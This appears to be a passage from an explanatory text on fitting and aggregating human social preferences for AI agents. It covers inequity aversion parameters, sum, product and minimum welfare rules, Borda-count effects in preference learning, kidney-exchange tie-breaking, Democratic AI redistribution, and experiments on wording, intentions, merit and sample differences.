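Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 descriptions of what to value, such as only their own payoff, or equality and the environment equally. Unlike GPT-4o, these models largely followed the descriptions. For the 23 descriptions that implied definite weights, the intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. Allowing the weights to differ from the instructions improved predictions of choices left out of the fit, even after re-estimating the errors, so the remaining differences are probably not just mistakes.

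Separating preferences from errors still requires assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. Abels and colleagues assumed that players are more likely than not to plan well and choose consistently, and they acknowledge that estimating everything together doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They also used only one wording for each game and each description, and the effect of new instructions on GPT-4o shows how much wording can matter. Their utility function has a single term for inequality, so it can't distinguish envy from guilt.

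The instructions conveyed broad priorities better than exact weights. When they were meant to put all the weight on the environment, the models gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. Across the three games, intended weights on money of one third and one half both resulted in weights just under 0.5. Ordinary-language instructions like these are therefore too imprecise to make an agent act on a fitted β of 0.24 rather than 0.33.

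## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even a designer who could give an agent an exact β would have to decide whose β to use. Suppose ten people share an agent that divides 100 dollars between whichever of them it is working for and a stranger who can't refuse. Six of the owners have a β of 0.4 and would keep everything. The other four have a β of 0.8 and would split the money evenly. The designer has four options:

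- **One average function.** The average β is 0.56, which is above 0.5, so the agent always splits evenly, and six of the ten owners disagree with it.
- **Several types.** The agent keeps everything for one type of owner and splits evenly for the other, but it has to find out which type it is working for.
- **One function per person.** In this example the result is the same as with two types. With real data, this option needs many more choices from each person.
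- **A rule that combines the functions.** The designer needs one whenever a single decision has to apply to everybody.

If the ten owners had to settle on one policy, the choice would depend on the rule for combining their preferences. Keeping everything is worth 100 − 100β to an owner, which is 60 for each of the six and 20 for each of the four, or 440 in total. An even split is worth 50 to each owner, or 500 in total. The even split therefore has the higher total utility, but keeping everything would win a majority vote. The policy with the higher total here is always the one an owner with the average β would prefer, because Fehr and Schmidt's formula is linear in β.

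### Sum, product and minimum

A collective utility function combines everyone's utilities into one number for the group. The most common ones are the sum (or average), the minimum, and the product, which economists call the Nash product. De Jong and Tuyls illustrate the product with a public goods game in which two players start with 10 each and contributions are multiplied by 1.5. The table also includes the sum and the minimum, and shows payoffs as gains or losses relative to keeping the 10.

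| Who contributes | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One player | −2.5 and 7.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Both | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The product makes no sense with negative numbers, so De Jong and Tuyls replace the −2.5 with zero. All three rules rank mutual cooperation first. They differ only in how they rank one player exploiting the other, which the sum places above no cooperation, the minimum places below it, and the product places level with it.

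In other cases, the three rules choose three different outcomes:

| Option | First person | Second person | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **11** | 18 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

Suppose we now multiply all of the second person's utilities by ten. That person would still make the same choices, but the sum is now highest for C and the minimum is highest for A. Only the product is still highest for B, because every product becomes ten times as large. De Jong and Tuyls mention this property, scale independence, and say it isn't immediately clear why it would be useful in the public goods game. It is useful with fitted functions, because we can't tell from someone's choices whether their utilities are larger than other people's or their choices are just less noisy. However, the product depends on where zero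 is. If we add 10 to each of the second person's utilities, the product is highest for A. In bargaining, the outcome without a deal is a natural zero, but many other problems don't have one.

To add different people's utilities, a designer needs a common scale. Inequity aversion models seem to provide one because they measure utility in money, but a dollar then counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one. Another method scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Someone who barely cares about the decision then has as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

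### Asking the public for the rule

De Jong and Tuyls also object that there are many collective utility functions and that choosing one takes careful investigation. One way to choose is to ask people. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, did this with a representative sample of 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom. They measured utility by life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and assumed that the steps are equally large and mean the same for everyone.

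Respondents learned that raising someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units, and then rated every higher step from 0 to 100. The median answers were:

| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina summarised the answers with the function

S = Σ Uᵢ^(1−η) / (1 − η),

where η measures aversion to inequality. (They call it α, which stands for envy elsewhere in this text.) With η at 0, this is the sum. As η approaches 1, it ranks outcomes in the same way as the product, and as η grows without limit, in the same way as the minimum. Their estimate is 0.48, about halfway between the sum and the product, which amounts to adding up the square roots of people's utilities. In the example with three options, this rule narrowly prefers B to A.

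The weights can change a decision. Raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9 helps more people than raising 1,000 from 2 to 3, but its weighted total is lower, at 75,000 units compared with 100,000.

People also disagree about how to combine conflicting preferences. Estimated η was 0.55 for respondents under 35 and 0.36 for those over 54. It was 0.49 for men and 0.38 for women, and 0.54 in households earning at least £60,000 compared with 0.44 in those earning under £20,000. Among people who rated their own life satisfaction at 7 or lower, it was about 0.5, but it was only 0.14 among those who rated it at 10. Estimates did not differ significantly between the four nations of the UK.

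Some of the variation comes from the question itself. One in five respondents said it made no sense to them, and their η was −0.10 because they tended to give every step the same value. For those who found it completely clear, η was 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may be too low. But respondents could not rate a higher step above 100, so they could not express the view that helping happier people is worth more than the first step. The method affects the results even more. When other researchers inferred the weights from gambles, a move from 8 to 10 was worth between 2 and about 13 percent of a move from 2 to 4, compared with more than half in Layard and Oparina's survey.

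A designer shouldn't simply apply this rule to fitted social preferences, which already include a dislike of inequality. With payoffs of 8 and 2 and Nunnari and Pozzi's average values for envy and guilt, the two people's utilities are about 6.0 and −0.8, a total of 5.2. Payoffs of 4.5 each give a total utility of 9, so the plain sum already favors the equal division, although it contains less money. Taking square roots would count the inequality a second time, and −0.8 has no real square root. It seems cleaner to apply a rule like this to people's own payoffs or wellbeing, or to add up the fitted utilities as they are.

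### What one model does with a mixed population

Many designers never choose a rule. They collect comparisons from many people, fit a single Bradley-Terry model to all of them, and treat the result as what people want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option:

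BC(a) = (1/m) · Σ P(a preferred to b),

where m is the number of options and the sum runs over all of them (an option ties with itself, which counts as one half). The fitted model gives a a higher utility than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each option any utility, and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs.

For example, suppose a designer asks how an agent should divide what several people have earned together. The options are by contribution (A), equally (B), and equally after deducting a pointless fee (C). Sixty percent of people rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Leaving out each option's tie with itself, the average probabilities are:

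- A: 60 percent against B and 60 percent against C, for an average of 60 percent.
- B: 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent.
- C: 40 percent against A and 0 percent against B, for an average of 20 percent.

The fitted model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A. It predicts that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, when only 40 percent do. Without C, A would have won. Nobody wants C, and unlike the decoy in the choice between Paris and London, it hasn't changed anyone's preference between A and B. It affects the result only because B beats it more often than A does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

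The majority could get A chosen by lying. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60 percent for A, 40 for B and 50 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how developers use their answers have an incentive to lie in this way.

In other cases, a majority's weak preference overrides a minority's strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, with mostly wealthy users. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, mildly annoys the wealthy users and is very valuable to the others. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it and 20 percent gain 10, showing it produces an average gain of 1.2 units. But users prefer the response without it in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

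More data of this kind won't help. If the poorer students gained 3 units instead of 10, the average effect would be a loss of 0.2, yet every comparison would be the same. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone. The ranking can be recovered if disagreement acts like random noise of equal strength for every option, but the grant example shows why this assumption may not hold.

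Designers can check whether a model obscures disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of utilities to each option instead of a single number, then calculated how much of the total variation was explained by differences between options. They used comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Differences between options explained 89 percent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the two were mixed. A second version of the method gave 63, 53 and 41 percent for the same three datasets. Because 53 percent came from the mixed data in one version and the harmlessness data in the other, the measure is useful for comparing datasets, but no fixed threshold can identify hidden disagreement.

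### Who gets a kidney

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a single set of public preferences into an allocation algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. Algorithms look for the largest possible set of swaps and often find several that are equally large.

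Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which characteristics of patients should and shouldn't count. Age had the most support, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though the question had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking was second (53 to 5) and general health third (44 to 9). Another 289 people then chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs of eight fictional profiles, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 answers.

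| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | How often chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Yes | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Yes | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Yes | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Yes | 6% | 0.003 |

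Everyone judged every pair, so the weights follow the same order as the percentages, as the Borda result implies. The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret. The first patient's weight is more than four times the second's because about four in five people are expected to choose the first, not because anyone thinks saving that patient is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues recognised this and used the weights only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps, so the algorithm would never let two patients go without a kidney to save one with a higher weight.

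Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62 percent of patients received a match with or without the weights. With the weights, patients with the most favoured profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Nearly all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. When the researchers replaced the weights with almost equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results barely changed. Little more than the ranking matters, so this design largely avoids the need for a common scale. The researchers don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, where doctors, patients and donors would need a say.

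When there is a tie, however, the majority's ranking always decides. By the fitted weights, about 30 percent of people would choose the young heavy drinker without cancer over the young light drinker with it, but the algorithm always decides against the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) replaced the fixed weights with a bell curve of possible weights for age, drinking and cancer, fitted to the same answers. Whenever a patient and donor join the exchange, the algorithm draws new weights from this curve and uses them to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney, so minority views decide some cases.

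In simulations, the recipients ranked higher on average under this method than under fixed weights or no weights, and the number of matches didn't fall. But Freedman measured the ranks with the same random draws that the new algorithm was maximising and the other two never used, so we would expect the new algorithm to do better on this measure. A better test would be to ask people which algorithm they prefer. Some might object that two patients with identical profiles can fare differently because of a random draw.

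### Grouping people by what they value

A designer who can treat groups differently may not have to merge their preferences. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that people broadly agree on what a value such as comfort means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their method learns one shared function for each value and a set of weights for each group. It finds the groups much as Van Leeuwen and Alger found types, except that it assigns each person to exactly one group.

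They applied the method to 388 rail travellers in Switzerland, who had each made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights matched 80.7 percent of the choices, and three sets, one for each group of travellers, matched 84.5 percent. The largest group, with about 262 people, put 92 percent of the weight on comfort. Another 88 or so put 70 percent on time, and the remaining 38 put 89 percent on cost. The method had no information about why people were travelling, but 23 percent of the time-conscious group were on business, compared with 9 percent of the whole sample, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

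The gain from grouping is small, about one more choice matched correctly for every three travellers. Some gain was expected, because the method puts people in whichever group best matches their choices. The function called "comfort" may also include whatever else helped to explain people's choices. The researchers, not the travellers, defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28 percent of comparisons neither route had both advantages, and the method could count either one as more comfortable. With a single group, it put 99 percent of the weight on comfort, and the researchers note that this freedom may be the reason.

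Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to longer interactions. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each person compares pairs of recorded episodes, once for each value ("which was safer?") and once overall.
2. The algorithm learns a reward function for each value from everyone's answers.
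3. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match their overall preferences, and then refits the weights.
4. It trains a policy that can follow any group's weights, and asks people to compare new episodes.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4.

The reward for group l is the weighted sum Rₗ(s, a) = Σ wₗᵥ·Rᵥ(s, a) over the values v. The algorithm searches for groups that represent their members well and are not too similar to one another.

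The researchers tested the new algorithm on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters who weighed professional practice against saving lives at any cost, and the other had 28 car users who cared about arriving, safety and comfort. The learned groups matched 96.8 percent of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8 percent of the car users'. The 2025 method, which doesn't ask for new comparisons during training, matched 91.5 and 77.1 percent. An existing algorithm that doesn't learn groups came closer, with 92.2 and 89.0 percent. The firefighters had five different sets of weights, and the new algorithm usually found four.

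The simulated people all agreed on what each value meant, so the test did not check the method's main assumption. Two real car users could well disagree about which of two trips was safer. The method also requires many answers from each person. Each simulated car user gave 400 before the main training began, which would take a real person more than an hour at ten seconds each. Grouping people only postpones settling the disagreement if the groups share a road or a budget, because someone then has to choose between the groups' policies.

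### Letting people vote on the rule

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system to design a rule that most people would vote for. Four people played a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One of them received 10 coins in every round, and the others received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. A redistribution rule then determined who got what from the pool. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones:

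- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on what fraction of their coins people put in.

Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and each of the others contributes both of their 2 coins. The pool grows from 11 to 17.6.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each of the others gets |
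|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the third rule, the richest player gets back half of what they put in and has little reason to continue, which hurts everyone.

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing, then trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A learning algorithm searched for the redistribution rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The researchers tried the rule on new people, added the results to the data and repeated this. No one had to write down a utility function or put different people's utilities on one scale.

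In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. The chance of playing the last rounds under a rule equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups, where three of the four players had only 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, not significantly different from a tie.

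The winning rule also rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to those who put in less than about half. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 follow-up, explains why the simpler rules are unpopular when people start out unequal. Libertarian redistribution widens the gap, which the poorer majority dislikes, and egalitarian redistribution discourages the richest player from contributing.

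Two comparisons show how much the human data helped. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule with simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. This rule paid mainly the poorer players, and the richest one soon stopped contributing. 57.2 percent of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. When players started with equal amounts, the two rules did equally well. They also trained 61 former players for about an hour to redistribute the money themselves, and paid them £2 per vote. People preferred the AI's rule to these referees by 63.3 to 36.7 percent.

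A vote ignores how strongly people feel, as do the comparisons in the Pell Grant example. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider this less serious in their game, where the minority is one rich player whose contributions the others need. A poor minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection. The researchers suggest adding safeguards to the objective, much as laws protect minorities.

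*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Hauser, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to a shared resource that people can exhaust, but trained the system to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. The resulting policy was more generous when resources were plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who didn't reciprocate. It produced a larger surplus than the standard rules, and players gained roughly equal amounts, although equality wasn't part of the objective. The researchers then studied the policy and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to people. The simpler rule performed about as well, and players liked it better.

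## Testing the function on people in new situations

A designer who fits a utility function to bargaining games and then builds it into a scheduling service assumes that people keep the same preferences from one situation to the next. When Oliveira and colleagues moved their learned rewards from a cooking game to a donation game, they watched how agents behaved there, but not how people did. Testing the assumption requires new choices by the same people:

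1. Fit the function to each person's choices in one set of situations.
2. Write down what it implies each person will do in a different set, before looking at any data from that set.
3. Compare these predictions with the actual choices, both on average and person by person.
4. Do the same for some simple rivals, such as "everyone is selfish" or "everyone makes the most common choice".

A correct prediction can be weak evidence for a utility function if other functions predict the same result. For example, Fehr and Charness report that when several proposers compete to make a deal with one responder, they outbid each other until the responder gets almost everything. Inequity aversion and pure selfishness both predict this.

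### Four games with the same people

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran this kind of test with 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London. Each person played four two-player games once, making decisions in both roles if the game had two. They learned no results until the end, when the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen game.

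The ultimatum game supplied each person's α. Participants went through every whole-pound division of £20 and marked which ones they would accept. Someone whose lowest acceptable offer is £6 must be indifferent somewhere between £5 and £6, so the researchers used £5.50. Accepting an offer of s is then worth exactly as much as refusing it, which gives

α = s / (2(10 − s)) = 5.5/9 ≈ 0.61.

A modified dictator game supplied β. Participants chose 21 times between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person, and an equal payment that ranged from nothing each to £20 each. Someone who first prefers the equal payment at £12 each is indifferent at about £11.50, so

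β = 1 − 11.5/20 ≈ 0.43.

The researchers left out eleven people who switched back and forth or had no single lowest acceptable offer. Leaving them out didn't change which results were significant.

The other decisions tested the parameters of the remaining 61 people. In a public goods game, each player had £10, and every pound contributed paid each player 70p. Contributing a pound therefore costs the contributor 30p and changes the gap between the players by a pound, so nobody with a β below 0.3 should contribute. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, players got £14 each if both cooperated and £10 each if both defected, while a lone defector got £17 and a lone cooperator £7. If the first player cooperates, the second player's utility is 14 from cooperating and 17 − 10β from defecting, so the second player should cooperate if β is above 0.3.

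First movers have to guess what the second player will do. Since 41 of the 61 people had a β above 0.3, a first mover who knew this should cooperate if their own α is below 0.52. Proposers in the ultimatum game should offer an even split if their β is above 0.5. Those with a lower β might also offer an even split if they expect responders to refuse a smaller offer.

| Choice | People predicted to make it | People who made it | Rate among those predicted to | Rate among the rest |
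|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an even split | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contributes nothing | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperates first | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Returns cooperation | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

(The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half.)

For the first three choices, the predicted and actual totals did not differ significantly. But the parameters were poor predictors of who made each choice, and the differences between the last two columns are not significant in these rows. For the fourth choice, by contrast, far fewer people returned cooperation than the function predicted, but those with a high β did so more than twice as often as the others (p = 0.055).

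Blanco and colleagues also fitted a single α and β to everybody's choices together, and got α = 0.91 and β = 0.38. Both values were significantly above zero and close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed in 1999 (0.85 and 0.315), so a researcher who saw only this pooled fit would have had no reason to doubt the function.

Simple rules predict the same decisions better than the parameters do. By the researchers' counts, the parameters correctly predict 35 of the 61 decisions about returning cooperation, while the rule "nobody returns it" gets 38 right. For first moves, the parameters get 30 right and "nobody cooperates" gets 40. For whether people contribute anything, the parameters get 38 right and "everybody contributes something" gets 44. The researchers could have chosen these rules in advance, because earlier experiments had found similar rates of cooperation and few people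 who contributed nothing.

### What did predict behaviour

People were not choosing at random. The table shows how strongly the six decisions correlated with one another.

| | β | Offer | Contribution | Cooperates first | Returns cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | −0.03 | **0.40** | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| β | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | **0.34** |
| Offer | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | **0.49** |
| Contribution | | | | 0.24 | **0.41** |
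| Cooperates first | | | | | **0.43** |

The correlations in bold are significant at the 1 percent level. Whether someone returned cooperation predicted their offers, contributions and first moves better than either α or β did. The researchers measured it with a single question, but used 42 choices to measure the function's parameters.

Inequity aversion doesn't explain some of the correlations. For example, people who returned cooperation also tended to cooperate first. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people expect others to be like themselves, so cooperative people expect others to return their cooperation. The same expectation would explain why people who demanded more as responders also offered more as proposers. About a third of the participants were consistent in a way that α and β don't capture. Nine offered an even split, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of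 their money, and eleven did none of these things.

The researchers' main explanation is that inequity aversion reflects different motives in different games. People may refuse an offer in the ultimatum game out of resentment, while their choice in the dictator game can only show how they think money should be divided. Each motive looks like a dislike of inequality when studied alone, but someone strongly driven by one may be only weakly driven by the other.

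The parameters may still be useful despite this result. With 61 people, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.35 or larger, so the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2. Participants also made most of the test decisions only once, and a single choice is a noisy measure. De Jong and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Dannenberg and others that found somewhat more support. The researchers sorted people by their estimated parameters, then paired them for a public goods game. The parameters explained some of the players' behavior, mainly when both people in a pair were fair-minded, and β mattered more than α.

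### When averages are enough

Suppose a function predicts that 40 of 100 customers will share, and 40 do. The 40 who share could be the 40 it predicted or 40 others. If the predictions were unrelated to who shared, about 16 of the predicted 40 would share by chance.

A designer who wants to know how much a new rule will raise total contributions needs only the figure of 40, as does someone who simulates a population or sets one offer for all customers. The names on the list matter when an agent bargains with a particular customer or decides for a particular owner. For these uses, the designer would do better to ask each person a question that closely resembles the decision the agent will face.

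For returned cooperation, β put people in roughly the right order but the cut-off was wrong. A designer could correct the cut-off with a modest number of choices from the new game. That would not help with first moves, because α did not predict who would cooperate.

Matching totals can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because in a small sample even a large error may not be statistically significant. The function predicted that 30 people would cooperate first and 21 did, but the sample was too small for that difference to be significant.

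### Wealth and priority

Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not include the other person's wealth. De Jong and colleagues asked students and staff at the University of Maastricht how they would divide imaginary sums of money in ultimatum games, and got 160 usable answers. Respondents first played with someone they knew nothing about, and 92 percent assumed this person was about as wealthy as they were. They then played with someone ten times richer or poorer.

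| Other player | Average offer from €10 | Average offer from €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times richer | 30% | 15% |
| Equally wealthy | 45% | 25% |
| Ten times poorer | 65% | 45% |

Inequity aversion can't explain offers above one half, whatever the parameters. De Jong, Tuyls and colleagues (2008) call the missing motive priority awareness. They give each person a priority p, which is higher for someone with a stronger claim, and a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the priority counts. The payoff x then becomes a perceived payoff,

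x̂ = (w/p)·x + (1 − w)·x,

and the perceived payoffs replace the real ones in the inequity aversion formula. If w is 1 and the priorities are 1 and 4, a 20–80 split counts as equal. With priorities of 1 and 10, a w of 0.5 makes 65 percent the poorer player's fair share, which matches the average offer from €10.

The formula has a flaw that a designer should fix before using it. Its result should depend only on the ratio between the priorities, but writing them as 0.1 and 1 instead of 1 and 10 raises the poorer player's fair share from 65 to 85 percent. The formula reproduces the most common answer in the robot survey, which puts the robot three metres from pickup point A, but this depends on an arbitrary choice. The researchers turned waiting times into payoffs by subtracting them from 4. Subtracting them from 3 would have put the robot four metres from A.

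The survey may overstate the effect. Respondents first answered without any information about wealth, so when it was added they probably assumed it should affect their answers. The survey also used hypothetical money, and average offers to an equal fell by 20 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums, compared with less than six points in the pooled experiments with real money.

A person's own wealth may matter too. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on three experiments in which 988 people in China could accept or refuse 2 yuan from someone who kept 8. Those with higher family incomes were more likely to refuse. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the Maastricht survey, since a rich person may give way to a poorer partner but still feel entitled to fair treatment by a stranger.

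### Intentions

People also care about what else the other player could have done. Fehr and Charness describe an ultimatum game by Armin Falk and others in which the proposer could either keep 8 and offer 2, or split the money 5–5. Responders refused the 8–2 offer 44 percent of the time, but only 18 percent of the time when the proposer had no alternative.

The payoffs are identical, so no utility function based on payoffs alone can explain the difference. Under inequity aversion, a person refuses a fifth of the money if their α is above one third. A designer would conclude that 44 percent of people have an α that high if they fitted the function to the first version, but only 18 percent if they used the second.

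Theo Offerman compared how people respond to deliberate and accidental help or harm. Either the first player's choice or a random device determined whether a second player was helped or hurt. The second player could then pay one unit to raise or lower the first player's payoff by four. Second players punished deliberate harm 83 percent of the time, but accidental harm only 17 percent of the time. They rewarded deliberate help 75 percent of the time and accidental help 50 percent of the time, a difference that wasn't significant in this small experiment. Deliberate harm also made them much angrier than accidental harm, while they were about equally pleased by both kinds of help.

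The economist Matthew Rabin added intentions to the utility function:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + ρ·f̃ⱼ·fᵢ,

where fᵢ is how kind i is to j, f̃ⱼ is how kind i believes j is being, and ρ is how much this matters. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so it pays to answer in kind. In a simple version, kindness is the difference between what someone gives you and the average of the most and least they could have given. An offer of 2 when 5 was possible falls 1.5 short of the average of 3.5. If 2 was the only possible offer, there is no shortfall and nothing to resent.

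This explains the refusals, but it makes behaviour harder to predict. The same game can have several equilibria, including some in which both players are hostile only because each expects the other to be. The function also requires data on what people believe about each other. Fehr and Charness complain that most experimenters have decided for themselves which actions are kind, instead of asking the participants.

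This means an agent's visible options can matter as much as its offer. A scheduler that assigns someone a bad slot because no other was free should draw fewer complaints than one that kept a better slot for somebody else. The designer has to test whether people judge a program's intentions as they judge a person's.

### Merit and luck

Most bargaining experiments divide money that the experimenter supplied, so no one has a special claim to it. When people work for the money, they gain a claim to it. In an experiment with Austrian army recruits that Fehr and Charness describe, two partners earned money together and one of them then divided it. When the work was split 62.5 to 37.5 percent, dividers who had done more took an average of 54.5 percent for themselves, and dividers who had done less took 42.7 percent. Both amounts lie between an equal split and a split in proportion to the work.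 Researchers deceived participants in many early studies of this kind, but later experiments without deception also found that people respect claims to earned money.

Ingvild Almås and colleagues tested the idea on representative samples from 60 countries, with 65,800 participants in all. Each participant could redistribute 6 dollars between two workers, one of whom had received all of it. Participants left much more inequality when the richer worker had been more productive than when that worker had won a lottery. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, was 26 percentage points higher on average. When the richer worker had won a lottery but lost 2 dollars for each dollar the poorer one gained, the coefficient was only 5 points higher than in the lottery without that loss.

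The effect of merit was 50 to 60 points in Canada, Australia and Portugal, but close to zero in India and China, where people already accepted a lot of inequality due to luck. In another experiment, American students let people keep more of what they had earned than of what they had won by rolling a die, while Kenyan villagers did not. Including merit in the function therefore solves one transfer problem, but it can create another if the designer estimates the function in one country and uses it in a different one.

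Even within one country, estimates can differ between samples. Fehr and Charness report that 18 percent of participants in the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, which supplied the "fair share" form of the utility function, thought people should keep whatever they had produced. In a later study with a broader sample of Norwegian and German students, the share was 35 percent.

Participants in the 60-country study gave up none of their own money, so their choices show what they consider fair but not how much they would pay for it. This makes the data better suited to setting a central rule than to predicting what people will do when they have something to lose.

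### Wording and added options

Capraro, Halpern and Perc base their case against utility functions that depend only on payoffs largely on experiments that change a game's wording while keeping its payoffs the same. In one by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, about two-thirds of players cooperated in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game", compared with about one-third when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

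A game's name may change what players expect of each other, not what they want. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect of the name when both players chose at the same time, but it disappeared when they moved one after the other. If the name changes only expectations, a designer should correct the agent's estimate of people's beliefs and keep the utility function unchanged.

But beliefs can't explain every effect of wording. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo had 567 people decide whether they or another person would get 50 cents. The other person had nothing to decide. Describing the same two actions with different words, ranging from "steal" to "donate", changed how often people gave up the money. Other participants' ratings of how morally wrong each word sounded could account for the differences.

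Options that people could easily ignore can have an even larger effect. John List ran dictator games in which 71 percent of people gave something to the other player. When he also let people take a dollar from that player, only 35 percent gave anything, and when they could take up to 5 dollars, only 10 percent did. Under inequity aversion, someone who is ahead and gives money away must have a β above one half. Taking money would widen the gap and lower that person's utility, so the new option should not affect them. Nicholas Bardsley ran similar experiments and, according to Blanco and colleagues, concluded that people see a dictator game with an option to take as a fundamentally different problem.

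One interpretation is that people give partly to avoid looking selfish, to themselves or to the experimenter. When taking is possible, someone can look decent just by leaving the other player's money alone. If so, a β estimated from an ordinary dictator game partly reflects this concern for appearances, and an agent with that β would be more generous than the people it represents whenever taking is an option.

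### Students and everyone else

Many of the published parameters come from students. Fehr and Charness compare students with the general population using a test that sorts people by how they weight another person's payoff when they earn more than that person and when they earn less. Altruists give it a positive weight in both cases, inequality-averse people do so only when they earn more, and spiteful people give it a negative weight.

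| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Austria (92 people) | 34% | 12% | 3% | 49% |
| Students, Poland (101) | 49% | 12% | 10% | 29% |
| Students, Germany (280) | 29% | 9% | 2% | 58% |
| General population, Denmark (885) | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
| General population, United States (1,000) | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| General population, Germany (2,794) | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |

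In Germany, the share of inequality-averse people is seven times as high in the general population as among students. An agent using student data to bargain with the German public would therefore greatly underestimate how many people resent having less than others.

Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis found no detectable difference between students and other adults, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The results may differ partly because the test mainly classifies people by whether a weight is positive or negative, so someone who would give up a few pence to reduce a gap counts the same as someone who would give up half their money. Nunnari and Pozzi averaged the sizes of the weights. They also compared studies that differed in many other ways.

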